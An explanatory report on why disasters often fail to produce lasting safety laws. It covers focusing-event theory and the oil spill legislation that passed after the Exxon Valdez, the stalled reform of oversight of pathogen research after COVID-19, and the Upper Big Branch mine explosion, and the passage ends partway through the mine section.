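# Catastrophes that failed to produce lasting safety reform

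## How a disaster becomes a law, and what counts as failure

Governments often write safety laws just after a disaster. In the United States, contamination at Love Canal in New York State led to the Superfund law on toxic waste, the gas leak at Bhopal in India led to a law on chemical emergency planning, and the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The journal article *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* cites these three cases as examples of a familiar pattern of Congress acting in response to a crisis.

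Lists of disasters that led to safety laws leave out accidents and attacks that killed many people, held the news for weeks and exposed a danger specialists had already described, yet prompted no legislation. In other cases, a reform passed but a later government dismantled it. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied why only some disasters lead to lasting reform, mostly using American cases. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because many people expect a serious accident to bring regulation. This report defines success as lasting reform, meaning a binding change in safety rules that authorities enforce and that survives changes of government and the return of normal politics.

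### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. After interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he concluded that statistics about a problem seldom draw attention by themselves. He thought a problem also needs a push from a disaster or crisis, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's own experience.

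That is too loose to test, since almost anything can become a symbol. In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland (1997) kept only the disasters and defined them. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition in full. Under this definition, the event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", so officials and industry have no time to agree on an account of it before others start asking questions.

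Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell on the day how much attention one will draw or how long it will last. He looked for effects over the following two years. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reports that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then try to widen the argument or contain it. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified before Congress more often than before and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general.

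The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, by contrast, did no visible damage, and people had taken sides on nuclear power years earlier. In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) recalls that the nuclear industry was keen to testify about the accident and presented it as proof that layered safeguards work. His earlier theory assumed that an event makes the cause of a problem clearer. By 2019 he thought that assumption incomplete at best, because a large event soon becomes a symbol that each side interprets in its own way.

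### Streams, windows and fading attention

A law requires more than attention. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise for years, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The politics stream consists of the party balance, pressure from interest groups and elected officials' sense of the national mood. The three streams meet in a policy window, a short period when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and those in power have a reason to adopt it.

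A disaster directly affects only the problem stream. It doesn't produce a policy proposal, and it may or may not shift the politics, so it is important to have a proposal ready beforehand. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out. Most policy windows close before anyone has used them, and advocates then have to wait for another. A summary of Kingdon published by the Commons Library lists the usual reasons windows close: people believe the problem has been dealt with, they conclude that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out.

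The proposal that passes after a disaster is the one that is ready, and it may not address the weaknesses the disaster exposed. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got weapons past airport screening and broke into cockpits that had no locks. Congress later dealt with both weaknesses, but its quickest major response was the Patriot Act, a set of criminal-justice and surveillance powers. By Birkland's account, the political right had wanted many of these powers for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not begin work until more than a year after they happened.

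Kingdon's model also explains change better than it explains why so many fields stay the same. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) addresses this gap with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly," a stable arrangement in which the same people control how everyone defines an issue and who gets a say in it. Disasters threaten these monopolies because they bring mostly hostile attention.

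In his classic account of public attention, *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public alarm about most domestic crises follows a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom", with little connection to whether conditions have improved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, a problem exists but only experts care. In the second, some event alarms the public into noticing the problem, and people are cheerfully confident that society can fix it. In the third, they see what a solution would cost and who would pay. Interest declines in the fourth. In the fifth, the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called a "twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

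Supporters of a bill need a vote while the public is alarmed, but opponents can delay it until discussion turns to costs. Birkland describes this delay as one of the two basic strategies after any disaster. Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that government activity on an issue peaks during or just after the height of public concern, which suggests that supporters have little time. Downs expected interest to fade and leave the problem more or less in place, whereas Birkland holds that a law or agency created during the alarm can keep working long after the public has lost interest.

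### The path of a bill in the United States

A federal safety bill can be stopped by any of several people before it becomes law. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces the bill, and it goes to one or more committees according to its subject. Most bills get no further, since a committee's chair can decline to take them up. A committee that supports the bill holds hearings, amends the text in a session called a markup and reports the result to the full chamber.

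A simple majority is then enough to pass the bill in the House. The Senate is harder because senators can prolong debate indefinitely. Since a 1975 rule change, ending debate on most bills has taken 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support. The main exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. If the two chambers pass different texts, a conference committee with members from both writes a common version, and each chamber votes again. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A veto point is any stage at which one actor can stop the bill.

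After a law is signed, an agency usually has to write the detailed rules. It publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. Then it needs inspectors, money and the will to impose penalties. All of this takes time. The Oil Pollution Act gave the Coast Guard and the industry a series of deadlines for preparing and approving spill response plans. According to *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, an article in the newsletter Environment Hawaii, those deadlines meant that even without further delay, the first ship with an approved plan would probably sail in August 1993, three years after the president signed the act.

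### A success: the Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Seventeen months later President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act. Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina had introduced the bill on 16 March, eight days before the spill, according to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, published by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency.

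This was also the eighth Congress in a row to consider some version of the bill. Jones, who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping and fisheries, called the process "perverse legislative hell" in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989), written a few months after the spill. The core of the proposal had hardly changed since 1975. Whoever spilled oil would be strictly liable up to a fixed limit, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault. Beyond that limit, a fund would pay for cleanup and damage, financed by a fee of a few cents or less on each barrel of oil. The existing federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million in June 1989, by which time Exxon had spent more than $200 million in Prince William Sound.

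So the policy stream was in good order. Jones's account also makes it possible to see where each earlier attempt stopped.

| Congress | How far the bill got | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 94th (1975–76) | Jones's committee approved it | A second House committee, Public Works, took no action |
| 95th (1977–78) | The House passed it 322–59; the Senate passed its own version | The Senate acted ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two |
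| 96th (1979–80) | The House passed it 288–11, and its sponsors then attached it to the Superfund bill | House and Senate negotiators dropped the oil provisions |
| 97th (1981–82) | Jones's committee approved it | The Reagan administration opposed it, and the House took no further step |
| 98th (1983–84) | The House passed it inside another bill | The Senate took no action |
| 99th (1985–86) | The House passed it inside two other bills; the Senate passed its own version | Negotiators dropped it from both House bills and could not reconcile the separate versions |
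| 100th (1987–88) | The House passed it inside a budget bill | Negotiators dropped it again |

Most of these rows involve a dispute over preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. Jones and his allies in the House wanted preemption so that shippers and insurers would face a single set of rules. A number of coastal states had stricter laws and wanted to keep them. Maine's dated from 1970, and 18 other states had copied it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Mitchell’s spill bill passes Senate*. Maine's Senator George Mitchell led the resistance, and his 1986 bill left state law untouched. Jones was a party to this dispute, so his account deserves some caution, but people with other loyalties named the same obstacle. Russell Randle, a lawyer who wrote a handbook on the act, told Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, that disagreement over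 preemption had stalled the effort until the Exxon Valdez spill provided the political push.

There were other large oil spills in the meantime. The Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in December 1976, not much less than the Exxon Valdez. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico lost at least 125 million from 1979. After the Argo Merchant spill, the House passed a bill within a year and the Senate passed a different one in October 1978, but the session ended before the two chambers could reconcile them. In 1980 the toxic waste at Love Canal and elsewhere drew Congress's attention away from oil altogether. Superfund, a nickname that Jones's committee had given to its own fund, became law without the oil provisions.

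The deadlock broke in 1989 because the side that favored preemption, which included the bill's own sponsor, lost the vote in the full House. On 21 June, three months after the spill, Jones's committee had voted 26 to 16 to go on preempting state liability laws. Two days later a tanker struck a reef off Rhode Island, and the day after that there were spills in the Delaware River and near Houston. On 8 November the full House overruled the committee, voting 279 to 143 to let states keep stricter laws and 213 to 207 to remove the limit on a spiller's liability in cases of negligence. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, called for a veto. *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*, in the Los Angeles Times, attributed the industry's loss of influence to the damage in Alaska and the Bush administration's new interest in the environment. Jerry Taylor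 of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later told Mulkern that Bush was building green credentials for his re-election campaign.

The House passed the whole bill the next day by 375 to 5. The Senate had passed its version in August 1989, but the bill nearly stalled in conference. *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported that the conference committee had made little progress in June 1990. That same month the tanker Mega Borg released 5.1 million gallons off Galveston. New spills did prod lawmakers, and in early August the Senate approved the final text 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0.

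Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit the unanimous votes to the Exxon Valdez spill together with three more that occurred within a single day in June 1989. That fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which finds that accumulated experience tends to create openings for policy change and one-off events tend not to. Birkland thinks the pictures mattered too, because same-day television footage of oiled birds and otters in a wilderness had an effect that the same volume of oil in an industrial harbour would not have had. The Exxon Valdez had nearly all of these conditions at once, along with a sympathetic president, a finished bill and a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel that Congress had enacted in 1986 to take effect once a liability law passed. Showing which conditions were necessary would therefore require comparing many disasters.

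The spill also broadened the bill, which for 14 years had chiefly concerned who pays. After the markup of June 1989, House leaders decided to add prevention and response. The final act required oil companies to prepare for spills and tankers to switch to double hulls, with more time for smaller ships. Judge Paez, of a federal appeals court, later described it as a regime "aimed at improving oil tanker safety". The act was still a compromise. Taylor recalled that Bush had threatened a veto unless it capped liability for damages, and the resulting limit of $75 million was disputed again after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010.

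### Four ways to fall short

If Jones's original bill had passed in 1976, spill victims would have been much better off, but tankers would still have had single hulls. Such an outcome is easy to mistake for safety reform, so it helps to name the different ways a disaster can fail to produce reform.

The plainest is no statute. Congress holds hearings, members introduce bills, and the session ends, as it did after the Argo Merchant.

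A statute on a side issue responds to a disaster but does not require anyone to run the dangerous activity more safely. Compensation is the most common subject; others include tougher penalties for offenders and money for security. The boundary is not sharp, because compensation laws can also encourage safety. Jones argued that strict liability would encourage "a higher standard of care", and a company that must pay for its spills does have a reason to avoid them. But that incentive is weaker than a legal duty to fit a second hull, particularly where the law caps the company's liability.

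A substitute for legislation is a commission, an agency reorganisation, an executive rule or a voluntary industry body used in place of a statute to respond to a disaster. Substitutes are attractive because they are fast. A president, for example, can appoint a commission within days without a vote.

The last kind of failure is a reform that is later weakened or repealed. After the Midwest floods of 1993, the Federal Emergency Management Agency began to promote measures taken before a disaster to limit its damage, an effort that culminated in a programme called Project Impact. The George W. Bush administration ended the programme in 2001. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland reports that officials saw it as frivolous community-building, and he concedes that hardly any data existed to prove them wrong.

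"Failed" is therefore a narrow judgement about binding safety rules, and it leaves room for a good deal of change. During the 14 years in which Congress passed no comprehensive law, states wrote their own, and a fee on Alaskan oil built up a separate fund of nearly $250 million. A resident of Maine might reasonably have said that the system was working. A new law also doesn't prove that legislators have learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing programmes without any check on whether those programmes work. The judgement also depends on when it is made. Oil spill legislation was a clear failure in 1988, but two years later it had succeeded, with a law built largely from parts of the failed bills.

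### Where the path breaks

Reform can fail early if experts and officials dispute what caused the harm, as they have over COVID-19. Legislators who can't agree on the cause have trouble agreeing on which research to restrict. Where the cause is clear, one operator may take all the blame. This rogue-operator account, which shaped the response to the 2010 Upper Big Branch mine explosion, attributes a disaster to the misconduct of one firm or person and so keeps blame away from the industry and its rules. Attention may also fade before the Senate votes, as it did after Deepwater Horizon. Finally, the parties may draw opposite lessons from the same event, as they have from US mass shootings. The existing law there sits in what political scientists call the gridlock interval, the range of policies that no bill can change because someone with the power to block it would do so.

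Sometimes a bill is ready but does not fit the accident, as happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In other cases, a commission, a reorganised agency or an industry body takes the place of a law. Sometimes investigators identify what operators need to do, but nobody makes them do it. This happened in Texas, where power plants failed in the cold in 1989, 2011 and 2021, with far more deaths in 2021.

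## When the cause is disputed: COVID-19 and oversight of pathogen research

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan identified the disease in December 2019, and by official counts it has killed more than seven million people. Most virologists think the virus, SARS-CoV-2, passed to people from an animal. Others, including several US intelligence agencies, think it more likely that the virus escaped during research. Two US presidents have since issued rules on experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Congress has passed no general law on such experiments, and a bipartisan bill has been pending before the full Senate since 2025.

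### What each account asks for

If the virus came from an animal, the obvious response is to control the wildlife trade, watch for new infections among people who handle animals, and study the viruses those animals carry. If it came from a laboratory, the response is to restrict laboratories. A government could do most of this at once, since market inspections and laboratory rules don't interfere with each other. The two responses conflict over research on dangerous viruses, which helps protect people from natural pandemics but risks starting one from a laboratory.

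The laboratory account also covers several possible accidents. A researcher might have caught an unaltered bat virus while collecting or handling samples, or a virus that the laboratory had changed. Most of the American debate has been about gain-of-function research, which alters an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Banning that research would not protect someone collecting samples in a bat cave. Preventing infections there takes protective equipment, training and inspections, which legislation would have to address separately.

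Anyone who dislikes a proposed remedy can ask for proof of the cause first. The request has some merit because, as IPS News points out, knowing whether the virus came from a wildlife market or a laboratory accident would help governments prepare for the next outbreak. But much of the missing evidence is in China, whose government has not released it, so a legislature that waits for proof may wait indefinitely. When Texans argued about whether wind turbines or gas supply had failed them in 2021, engineers could at least examine the power plants' records. A pandemic that someone planned with an AI system's help might leave investigators with as little evidence as COVID-19 has.

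### What the investigators concluded

The case for an animal origin rests on precedent and on evidence from a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. The related SARS virus of 2002 reached people through traded animals. Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had links to the Wuhan market. Researchers later found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible species in the same part of the market, but nobody has found an infected animal from there.

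The case for a laboratory origin is more circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology kept a large collection of bat coronaviruses and experimented on some of them. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in bats in southern China and Laos, more than a thousand kilometres from Wuhan. No published evidence shows that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, or a virus similar enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak.

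The World Health Organization (WHO) has investigated the origins of COVID-19 twice. Its first study, in 2021, called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". It then appointed a new panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, which published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* in June 2025. The panel found that most of the accessible evidence supports a jump from animals to people, but it could not rule out an accidental laboratory event, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Announcing the report, WHO's director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" and again appealed to China for information (WHO, 2025).

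FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19’s origin* reports that one member of the panel resigned in the week the report was published and three others asked to have their names removed. The chair, Marietjie Venter, said that the laboratory theory was "not backed up by science" but that the panel could not exclude it, because the panel had never received biosecurity records or viral sequences from early Wuhan cases. Twenty-three of the original members later explained their reasoning in the journal *Nature*. In an extract republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *COVID’s origins*, they say that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. That is a fair description of the literature, but researchers can only publish on the evidence they can obtain, and they have obtained far more from the market than from the laboratory.

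American intelligence agencies disagreed even with access to secret material. Science-Based Medicine summarises their position as being unable to reach a confident conclusion without more evidence. In their declassified assessments, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, favoured natural exposure with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. The CIA, long undecided, also favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence. In intelligence usage, "low confidence" means that the sources are thin or doubtful, so an agency can hold such a view while thinking it may well change. A senator in 2025 could therefore accurately cite the WHO panel against the laboratory theory or the CIA in support of it.

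### Whether the pandemic was a focusing event

The argument over origin also had unusually long to develop, because the pandemic built up over weeks and then lasted for years. DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against each part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event during the first year of the pandemic, and it met only some of them. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, at least for Americans, and the harm did not fall on one place or community. Officials also knew about it before the public did. By the paper's chronology, the US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January 2020, two days before the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak, and heavy coverage began only in February and March.

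COVID-19 still drew enormous attention. The researchers counted how often COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza appeared in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, and compared the counts with the number of cases worldwide. An increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. For SARS, an increase of one standard deviation went with increases of 16 and 32 per cent. The researchers appear to have read their regression coefficients directly as percentages. This type of model normally uses a log scale, on which the COVID-19 increase in *Record* entries would be closer to a doubling. The COVID-19 estimates also rest on only nine months of the pandemic.

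Congress used the attention to fund relief, passing eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the autumn of 2020, including the $2 trillion CARES Act. Each law funded economic support, testing or care, or loosened the rules of an existing programme, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues connect this to the length of the crisis. A disaster that lasts for months can open several policy windows, but while people are still falling ill, legislators will naturally use those windows to help them. Members of Congress also worked from home for much of the year and voted on little except urgent business.

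The paper forecast that Congress would probably reform the public health system once the pandemic receded. By then Americans had spent two years fighting over masks, school closures and vaccines, and the origin of the virus had become part of the same fight.

### American rules since 2017

The rules in force when the pandemic began dated from 2017. The US government had paused funding in 2014 for some gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It lifted the pause after adopting a review framework called P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight). A panel of health department officials had to weigh the risks and benefits of any project likely to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before the department funded it. Few projects reached the panel, partly because the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

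In early 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, recommended ending those exemptions and reviewing any experiment that might reasonably be expected to turn a pathogen into a pandemic threat, even if the pathogen was fairly harmless to begin with. The board can only advise, but the Biden administration adopted much of its proposal in a policy of May 2024, which combined P3CO with separate rules on research that could be misused. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the new policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments subject to review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers. Universities had until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

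On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

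The 2026 policy drops the list of regulated pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It forbids federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to useful treatments and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. A project that merely might lead to one of them can be funded only if a new government-wide board reviews it and recommends funding. Scientists therefore have to judge, before they run an experiment, whether it carries a "substantial risk" of such an outcome or only a possibility. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, adds that they could also be liable under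 the False Claims Act, a law against deceiving the government to obtain money.

The policy works through conditions on federal money, so it has limited reach over privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science grants must assess all its work in the field, including projects that a company or foundation pays for, and must report the dangerous ones to its main federal funder each year. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to make plans for stopping those projects but does not require it to stop them. A company with no federal funding has no duties under the policy, only a warning that carelessness may count against it if it ever applies for that funding. The drafters acknowledged this gap in a footnote, which says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, was still quoting that footnote in a client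 newsletter in November.

Private laboratories are subject to some binding law. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who holds certain pathogens or toxins, regardless of who funds the work, and the 2026 policy leaves it in place. But the programme is based on a list of agents, so it can miss one that becomes dangerous only after someone modifies it.

Congress has passed one relevant provision, as part of a December 2022 spending law. It requires periodic review of the research policies, and the government relies on it to draw up lists of foreign institutions that may not receive money. The provision leaves the executive branch to decide which domestic experiments are too dangerous to fund.

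| Measure | Legal form | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework (P3CO) | Executive guidance | Federal health funders and their grantees | Replaced |
| Provision in the December 2022 spending law | Statute | Federal agencies | In force |
| 2023 biosecurity board report | Advice | Nobody | Partly adopted in 2024 |
| May 2024 policy | Executive policy | Federal funders and their grantees | Replaced |
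| May 2025 executive order | Presidential order | Federal agencies | In force |
| July 2026 policy | Executive policy | Federal funders and their grantees | Issued; agencies are still putting it into practice |
| Risky Research Review Act | Bill | Would bind federal agencies | No Senate vote |

The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 by Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, is the main attempt to put review into law. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency with members from outside government, and federal agencies would need the board's approval to fund high-risk research. LegisTrack's *Risky Research Review Act* describes the board's decisions as binding, which would make it stronger than the review board in the 2026 policy, whose advice a funding agency can decline. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous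 Biological Experiments* makes the conservative case that the final say should move from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which awards most of the grants, to people with no institutional or financial stake in the work. Like the executive policies, though, the bill deals with federal funding, so a laboratory funded entirely with private money could ignore it.

A Senate committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024. It never received a floor vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). Paul, who by then chaired the committee, reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and the committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 in July. The last step recorded in wtfvote.us' *Risky Research Review Act* is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar.

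### Acting on a probability

A rule can be worth having even if the accident it guards against probably did not happen last time. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 comes once in 50 years and costs $10 trillion. Someone who gives COVID-19 a 10 per cent chance of having started in a laboratory might, as a rough guide, give the next pandemic the same chance. Suppose too that stricter oversight would prevent a quarter of the pandemics that research causes, and would cost $2 billion a year in paperwork, delay and abandoned projects. The expected benefit each year is

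1/50 × 10% × 25% × $10 trillion = $5 billion,

or two and a half times the cost. With these figures the rule pays for itself at any probability above 4 per cent. People who put the chance at 10 per cent and people who put it at 60 per cent disagree sharply about Wuhan, but they should vote the same way on the rule.

The result depends much more on how useful the research is. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a public statement by ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, that shutting down the kinds of research the 2026 policy covers would impede the country's ability to respond to future outbreaks. Suppose ASM is right, and slower work on vaccines and drugs makes every natural pandemic 2 per cent more costly. That adds 1/50 × 90% × 2% × $10 trillion, or $3.6 billion a year, to the cost of the rule,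 enough to make it do slightly more harm than good. But in *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson challenges researchers to name one case in which dangerous, rather than ordinary, gain-of-function work helped to develop a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine. A legislator would learn more from an answer to that challenge than from another report on the market.

American politicians argued mainly about Wuhan, most likely because the pandemic's origin affected who could be blamed. NIH had helped pay for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute through an American non-profit group, so if the virus came from the laboratory, officials in Washington as well as in China could be held responsible. If it came from an animal at a market, no one in the United States would be comparably to blame. Politicians who supported new limits on pathogen research could therefore seem to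 accept the accusation against the laboratory, while those who opposed limits could seem to be covering something up.

Supporters of the Risky Research Review Act also tied the bill to the accusation. In *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), published by his Senate office, Paul demanded accountability for "grave oversights" that the pandemic had revealed. The Blaze's *Sen Rand Paul proposes legislation to create security board* highlighted the claim that with such a law ten years earlier, "we could have prevented the COVID pandemic". Anyone who believes the virus came from an animal has to reject that claim, and can then easily reject the bill too. The sponsors could have argued that laboratory accidents are a risk whatever happened in 2019. That argument is sounder, but it is less exciting and gives an angry public nobody to hold responsible.

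The committee votes don't fit this explanation well, however. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee in 2024, negotiated the text with Paul, and only two Democrats opposed it the following year. Senators who disagreed about the origin of the virus could evidently agree on a review board. The dispute better explains the four-year wait for this bill than why the Senate has not taken it up since. The May 2025 executive order may also have made a statute seem less urgent.

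### Whether the executive measures count as reform

Supporters of the 2026 policy would say reform has already happened. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson, who thought the 2024 policy was weak, calls the 2026 policy excellent. NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so a condition on its grants applies to many laboratories. A five-year ban could end a scientist's career. The government has also begun to address ordinary laboratory accidents. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a biosafety policy that would extend its almost 50-year-old guidelines on genetic engineering to all biohazards.

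These rules bind anyone who depends on federal grants, but they may not last. Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, and a new president ordered its replacement the day before it was due to take effect. The 2026 policy rests on the same kind of authority, so the next president could discard it just as quickly. Its link to one side of the origin dispute makes that more likely. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information sites with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic. A president who doesn't believe that account would inherit restrictions closely associated with it.

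Enforcement has hardly started. The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance. Research that NIH paused in 2025 stays paused until both exist. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects are paused and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. It also reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy's purpose is to chill infectious disease research in general.

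By the standard of lasting reform, the 2026 policy is still a substitute for legislation. Some of its critics might be glad of that, because a badly drafted rule is easier to fix if it isn't a statute. The Risky Research Review Act would give federal review a firmer legal basis, but it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

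## When one operator takes the blame: the Upper Big Branch mine explosion

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in Montcoal, West Virginia, killed 29 miners and injured two others. It was the worst coal mine disaster in the United States in 40 years. The cause was not in serious doubt for long. Investigators agreed that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had broken basic safety rules, and a jury later convicted the company's former chief executive. Yet Congress passed no mine safety law in response. Massey had behaved so badly that legislators could blame the whole disaster on one company, which the government could already punish under existing laws.

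### How the mine exploded

The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) interviewed 269 people and reconstructed the explosion as a chain of three events. In the first, a little methane ignited at Massey's shearer, a machine with rotating drums that cut coal as it travels along the coal face. Two of the shearer's cutting bits had worn flat and seven water sprays were missing, so when the bits hit sandstone, they probably left streaks of metal hot enough to light the gas.

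The flame burned for about two minutes before it reached a larger pocket of gas. The gas had collected there because a roof fall had restricted the airflow. Massey's approved plan called for two rows of extra roof supports in that passage, but the company had installed only one.

The small gas explosion at Upper Big Branch ignited coal dust that had been building up for months. In a clean mine, the explosion would not have spread. Mine operators are supposed to spread rock dust, usually crushed limestone, over coal dust to keep it from burning, but Massey had spread far too little. The dust explosion killed men as far as 5,000 feet from the point of ignition.

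Massey had also hidden hazards from inspectors. Staff at the surface warned miners underground whenever an inspector arrived, giving them time to fix or conceal violations. Managers recorded some hazards only in a private production book, not in the book the law required them to show inspectors. Miners risked their jobs if they stopped work to deal with a danger, and in about four years none complained to MSHA about conditions underground.

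Massey blamed a sudden flood of natural gas, which would have made the explosion closer to a natural disaster, and denied that coal dust had played an important part (Occupational Health & Safety, *Massey Disputes Critical State Report*, 2011). MSHA tested this theory and rejected it because the path of the flame, the pressure of the blast and the small amount of methane in the mine did not fit. An independent panel appointed by West Virginia's governor also blamed the company. In *Upper Big Branch*, McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011) described the disaster as a failure of basic safety practices and wrote that Massey "broke faith with its workers" (quoted in EHS Today, *Report Slams Massey Energy for Its Role in Upper Big Branch Mine*).

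### What the inspectors missed

MSHA already knew that Upper Big Branch had a poor safety record. In an internal review, MSHA (2012) counted 684 violations that its inspectors had cited there in the 18 months before the explosion. In fiscal year 2009, they issued more citations and orders for "unwarrantable failure" (aggravated carelessness) there than at any other mine in the country.

The same inspectors missed the conditions that turned a spark into a disaster. They went through the passage with the missing roof supports four times between December 2009 and the explosion but never cited the company for the missing supports. They failed to recognise dangerous coal dust in several areas, and in older parts of the mine they judged the rock dust by eye instead of taking samples. The reviewers attributed much of this to inexperience. Budget cuts before 2006 had shrunk the agency's workforce,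 and its lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had been with the agency for 13 to 52 months.

The reviewers still found no evidence that MSHA's staff or its standards had caused the explosion. The labor secretary had asked four outside specialists for a second opinion, and this Independent Assessment Panel thought the finding understated the agency's role. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of an Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), the panel accepted that Massey had caused the explosion and asked whether better enforcement would have prevented it. Inspectors could not have prevented the spark, because a cutting bit can wear out between visits. But Massey could not hide missing roof supports or dust throughout the mine. If inspectors had enforced the roof plan on any one of those four visits, the gas would have been less likely to build up. If they had enforced the dust rules,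 either the dust would have been harmless or the mine would have been idle. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

MSHA had also failed to use its strongest power. Under the Mine Act of 1977, the agency must issue a special notice to any mine with a pattern of serious violations. After that, each time there is a new serious violation, miners must leave the affected area until the company fixes the problem. The notice stays in effect until the whole mine passes an inspection.

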